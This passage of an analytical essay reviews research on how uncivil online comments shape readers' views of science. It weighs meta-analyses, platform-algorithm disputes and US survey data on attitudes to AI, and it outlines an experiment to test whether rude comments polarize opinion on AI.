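Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, help show how large the effect might be, though neither pools tests of the nasty effect itself. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022), in *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation*, combined 35 experiments on political incivility in video and other media. Incivility lowered political trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly 1% of the variance, which is about the same as Shanahan's figure for the comments experiment. They found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, so the true average may be smaller. The effect on political participation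 was close to zero.

In the other meta-analysis, *Are online users influenced by what other users say?*, Chen and Xia (2024) pooled 31 studies, with 7,438 participants, that compared comments agreeing with a message and comments opposing it. Readers' beliefs and attitudes tended to follow the comments, with a correlation of 0.29, or about 8% of the variance, though results differed widely between studies. In one study, on nanotechnology in food, supportive comments lowered the risk that readers perceived and critical ones raised it. These findings are relevant to the claim in the *New York Times* essay that "it's not the content of the comments that matters. It's the tone." The experiment could not show this, because the researchers kept the content the same in both conditions.

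The correlation was 0.38 when all the comments took the same side, but fell to 0.14 when a minority dissented, a result that chance could explain. *Influence of social media comments on opinions about news* found a similar effect of content in two preregistered studies of 220 people each, in the United States and Germany. Participants read real headlines with real Facebook comments, and their opinions moved towards the mood of the comments, most of all when their earlier attitudes were weak. A polite thread in which everyone agrees may therefore change readers' opinions more than one in which two sides trade insults.

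## What the findings say about online debate on AI

Brossard and Scheufele discuss AI both as a topic that people argue about and as the technology that selects what they read. They do not present the nasty effect as a finding about AI. That rude comments divide readers over AI is an inference from an experiment on nanosilver and needs separate evidence.

### From commenters to algorithms

Brossard and Scheufele (2022) opened *The chronic growing pains of communicating science online*, a short article in *Science*, by repeating their 2013 warning about online dynamics. They listed AI, COVID-19 and genetic engineering as issues on which scientists are only one of many voices competing for attention.

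Brossard and Scheufele thought scientists were competing badly. Scientists mostly reached people who already followed science, even with expensive series on television and streaming services. In arguments on social media, professional norms required them to put reliable evidence before persuasion, a rule few other participants had to follow. But Brossard and Scheufele thought the greatest problem was that platforms' algorithms increasingly determined which evidence reached which people. These algorithms choose content using data on each person's preferences and social circle, so they can bring scientists followers who like science while cutting them off from everybody else. The two researchers wrote that AI might eventually reduce reliable information about COVID-19 to a trickle for people who seldom look at credible science.

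Training scientists to communicate better would therefore treat only a symptom. Brossard and Scheufele recalled that when an IBM supercomputer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, nobody called for better training for chess players. They wanted scientists, platforms and democratic institutions to work together instead. The comparison explains why training might fail, but it gives no reason to expect a partnership to succeed, especially with companies whose algorithms they described as profit-driven.

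By July 2026 Scheufele no longer looked to the companies for a solution. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*, he said markets would not fix the problem because the current business model works too well. He called meaningful regulation "the only credible path" but did not say what the rules should require.

Scheufele also warned of a newer danger, that AI can word a message to suit one person's preferences in real time. He expected this to take manipulation, already a serious problem, to "15 on a 10-point scale". Yet in the same interview he advised scientists to frame messages around their audience's values, giving the example of American conservatives, who increasingly talk about energy independence instead of climate change. AI tailoring would do much the same for one person at a time. Scheufele accepted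 that such tailoring could help in emergencies but objected to its commercial and political use, so any rules would have to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

The two researchers were already worried about search engines in 2013, but their best-known evidence concerned other readers' comments. Their later concern is mainly with the platforms. The comments experiment offers little support for it, because every participant read the same post, which was not selected by an algorithm or tailored to them. The experiment and the later warnings share only the idea of motivated reasoning, which a system that knows people's values might exploit.

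### The dispute over research on platforms

Another of Scheufele's recent articles concerns the difficulty of studying these algorithms. In *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters*, published in PNAS on 30 June 2025, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele argue that scientific organizations have struggled to adapt partly because platforms prevent researchers from producing reliable data.

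Isabelle Freiling explained the problem in the University of Utah's *'The elephant in the room' for science communication*. Researchers can request data from a platform, such as all posts containing the word "AI", but the platform has already processed the data in ways they cannot see. If they work with the company, they get fuller data but have a conflict of interest. Freiling said nobody would accept such conflicts in research on drugs or tobacco. The three authors want researchers to have access to unfiltered data, follow information across several platforms, and keep control of core tasks such as defining misinformation. The Utah account mentions AI as a high-stakes issue with no clear solution, but the article's main example is COVID-19.

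González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) objected in the same journal with *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly disagreed that recent academic studies had given industry partners control over the coding of variables, or that these studies were part of an effort by platforms to escape responsibility for harm.

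*Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers. It adds that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used "break glass" measures while these collaborations were collecting data. The measures changed the algorithm to reduce polarization, and none of the original publications explicitly mentioned them.

This dispute matters because the studies done with Meta are the best evidence against blaming algorithms for polarization. Around the 2020 US election, researchers had some users leave Facebook or Instagram. For others, they made the feed chronological, removed reshared posts, or cut content from like-minded sources by a third. Munger writes in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that the estimated effects clustered near or below the threshold of statistical significance.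 If algorithms were a main cause of polarization, changing them should have made a clearer difference.

The break-glass measures weaken this objection. If Meta had already made its normal feed less divisive, comparing that feed with an altered one would understate the usual algorithm's effect. An experiment that reordered people's feeds on X did change their feelings towards the opposing party. The Meta experiments tested political effects, so they don't show whether algorithms determine who sees which science.

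They are more relevant to another claim in the 2022 article, that extreme attitudes to vaccines and climate change grow in separate echo chambers, where people mostly see views like their own. In their literature review *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues caution that people often use such terms in public debate in ways that do not match the research. Brossard and Scheufele's claim about who receives which information is therefore better supported than their claim about how this affects people's attitudes.

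### How Americans divide over AI

Neither side of that dispute measured opinions of AI. The Wisconsin group surveyed 2,519 US adults about AI in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which Scheufele and Brossard co-authored, reports that 48.6% put AI in the top two of five categories for risk to society, while 25.5% put it in the top two for benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. The table compares the two surveys by party.

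| Opinion | Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is in the top two risk categories for society | Eom and colleagues | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| AI is in the top two benefit categories for society | Eom and colleagues | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Supports federal funding for AI research | Eom and colleagues | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41% | 46% | 36% |
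| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 69% | 53% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by less than two points on risk and by five on AI's overall impact. With subgroups of this size, the five-point difference could be due to chance. The parties differ more about what government should do, by about ten points on federal research funding and 22 on regulation, perhaps because answers to these questions also reflect views about government spending and control. The gap on regulation did not grow over the four months before the summer survey. In the spring it was 24 points, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government was doing too little.

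The Wisconsin report's tables are a better guide than its written summary. According to the summary, 84.2% of Republicans think AI will be at least somewhat beneficial for society, which would put them well ahead of the other groups. The table gives 75.6%, almost the same as Democrats (75.5%) and independents (74.1%). The tables also contain a mistake. Overall, 61.2% of respondents supported AI research, but the party breakdown for that question totals 46.5% and repeats the figures for federal funding. The report therefore does not show how support for the research itself differs by party.

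Americans' views of AI's risks differ more by age than by party. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 put AI in the top two risk categories, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

### Would the nasty effect carry over?

The nanosilver experiment divided readers by their support for the technology, and Americans also differ in their support for AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 61.2% said they supported AI research, about 20% said they did not, and the rest took neither side. In the same survey, 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and 49.5% disagreed.

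This kind of division can exist even when the parties hold similar views. Suppose that half of each party supports AI and half opposes it, and that rude comments shift people as they did in the nanotechnology study. Supporters' average risk rating would fall by 0.15 points and opponents' would rise by 0.25. Both parties' averages would rise by 0.05 points, so a survey that compared only Democrats with Republicans would still show no gap, even though supporters and opponents had moved 0.40 points further apart.

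General attitudes to science are more likely than party to divide people on AI. Eom and colleagues measured the "cultural authority of science", which combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science benefits society. Support for AI research was 74.9% among people who scored high and 50.2% among those who scored low. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because someone who expects science and technology to do good will probably expect the same of AI. The pattern on risk was weak, with 52.9% of low scorers, 44.4% of the middle group and 48.4% of high scorers choosing the top two categories.

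Religiosity is harder to assess because the Wisconsin report does not break its results down by religion. The report does show widespread moral unease. In it, 59.4% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64.4% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. Religious values might well shape these answers, which would make AI a plausible subject for the religiosity effect, but the figures cannot show that rude comments would trigger it.

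AI differs from nanotechnology most in how familiar it is to the public. The explanation for the nasty effect depends on readers knowing little about the technology, as most did about nanotechnology. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 59% had used it at least a few times in the past month. In the Wisconsin survey, 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. People who have had that experience can use it to judge AI, rather than relying only on a stranger's comment.

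This makes the effect less likely for AI in general but does not rule it out, since the small Zurich study found the effect only for the better-known of its two technologies. People also learn little about AI in weapons or medical research from using a chatbot.

Opinions on particular AI disputes may be easier to change than opinions of AI as a whole. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people expecting a negative impact on the country barely changed (42% and 39%), while opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The surveys do not show why opposition rose, and comments are only one of many possible influences. Still, researchers are more likely to find the nasty effect in a new local dispute than in a general article about AI.

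Another reason Anderson and colleagues studied online discussion was that it could give people a place to talk about issues that traditional media rarely cover. They now cover AI regularly, so a rude thread about it is one influence on readers' views alongside news reports and personal experience.

How often readers see incivility depends on where they read. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) labelled Reddit posts using a language model checked against human judgements. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic. In general AI communities the figure was 4.4%, close to the 4% of uncivil comments that Suhay's team found on newspaper blogs. The most hostile threads therefore reach people who chose to join arguments about AI and who probably have firmer opinions than the average reader of a news story.

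AI may itself be changing the tone of online debate. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that since ChatGPT appeared, online political discussion has become more polarized in content and more civil in tone. The tone also improved in comments that the researchers classified as human-written, but people may have written some of these with help from AI, so AI could still account for part of the improvement. If the same is happening in discussions of AI, counting insults would be a poor way to measure how divided people are.

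### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared civil and uncivil comments under news about AI. *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 overview by Kessler, Mahl and colleagues of a journal's special issue, describes several studies of what people think of AI or how they use it, but none that makes this comparison.

The closest experiment is about self-driving cars. *Effect of autonomous vehicle-related eWOM on (fe)males' attitude and perceived risk* varied whether online remarks about the cars were positive, negative or mixed. This made no difference to people's attitudes, but those who read mixed remarks perceived the most risk. Disagreement might therefore worry readers even when nobody is rude. The study did not vary civility, so it cannot show how insults would change these results.

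Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025) studied polarization more directly in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*. They randomly assigned 132 Chinese undergraduates to spend six weeks learning about AI through a structured course, group discussion or their own research. The study was about how people engage with information, and six weeks of study is very different from a few minutes with a comment thread.

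A proper test could borrow from Lu and Tu (2024). *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication* reports an online experiment with 522 people, which used an invented social media post promoting mask wearing to study readers' earlier attitudes and the slant and tone of comments. Varying slant and tone separately lets researchers distinguish the effect of commenters' arguments from the effect of their rudeness.

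In an experiment on AI, researchers would first record participants' support for the technology, religiosity, party, knowledge and use of AI. They would need to measure support and use separately because the two are related. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. All participants would then read the same balanced article. One group would see no comments, another would see polite ones, and the rest would see comments in which supporters, critics or both were rude. The group without comments would provide the baseline that the 2014 experiment lacked.

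Afterwards, participants would rate AI's risks against its benefits on the original five-point scale and answer questions about what the article reported. They should also say whether they thought people wrote the comments, since readers who suspect a chatbot wrote them may discount insults. Repeating the experiment with a familiar use of AI and an obscure one would test whether familiarity matters.

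Such a study would have to be large. Suppose answers typically lie one point from the mean, supporters and opponents are equal in number, and rude comments truly widen the gap between them by 0.20 points, half the original estimate. Researchers would then need about 3,100 people, split between the polite and rude groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A third group that sees no comments, as large as each of the other two, would bring the total to roughly 4,700. Any groups in which only one side is rude would add to that.
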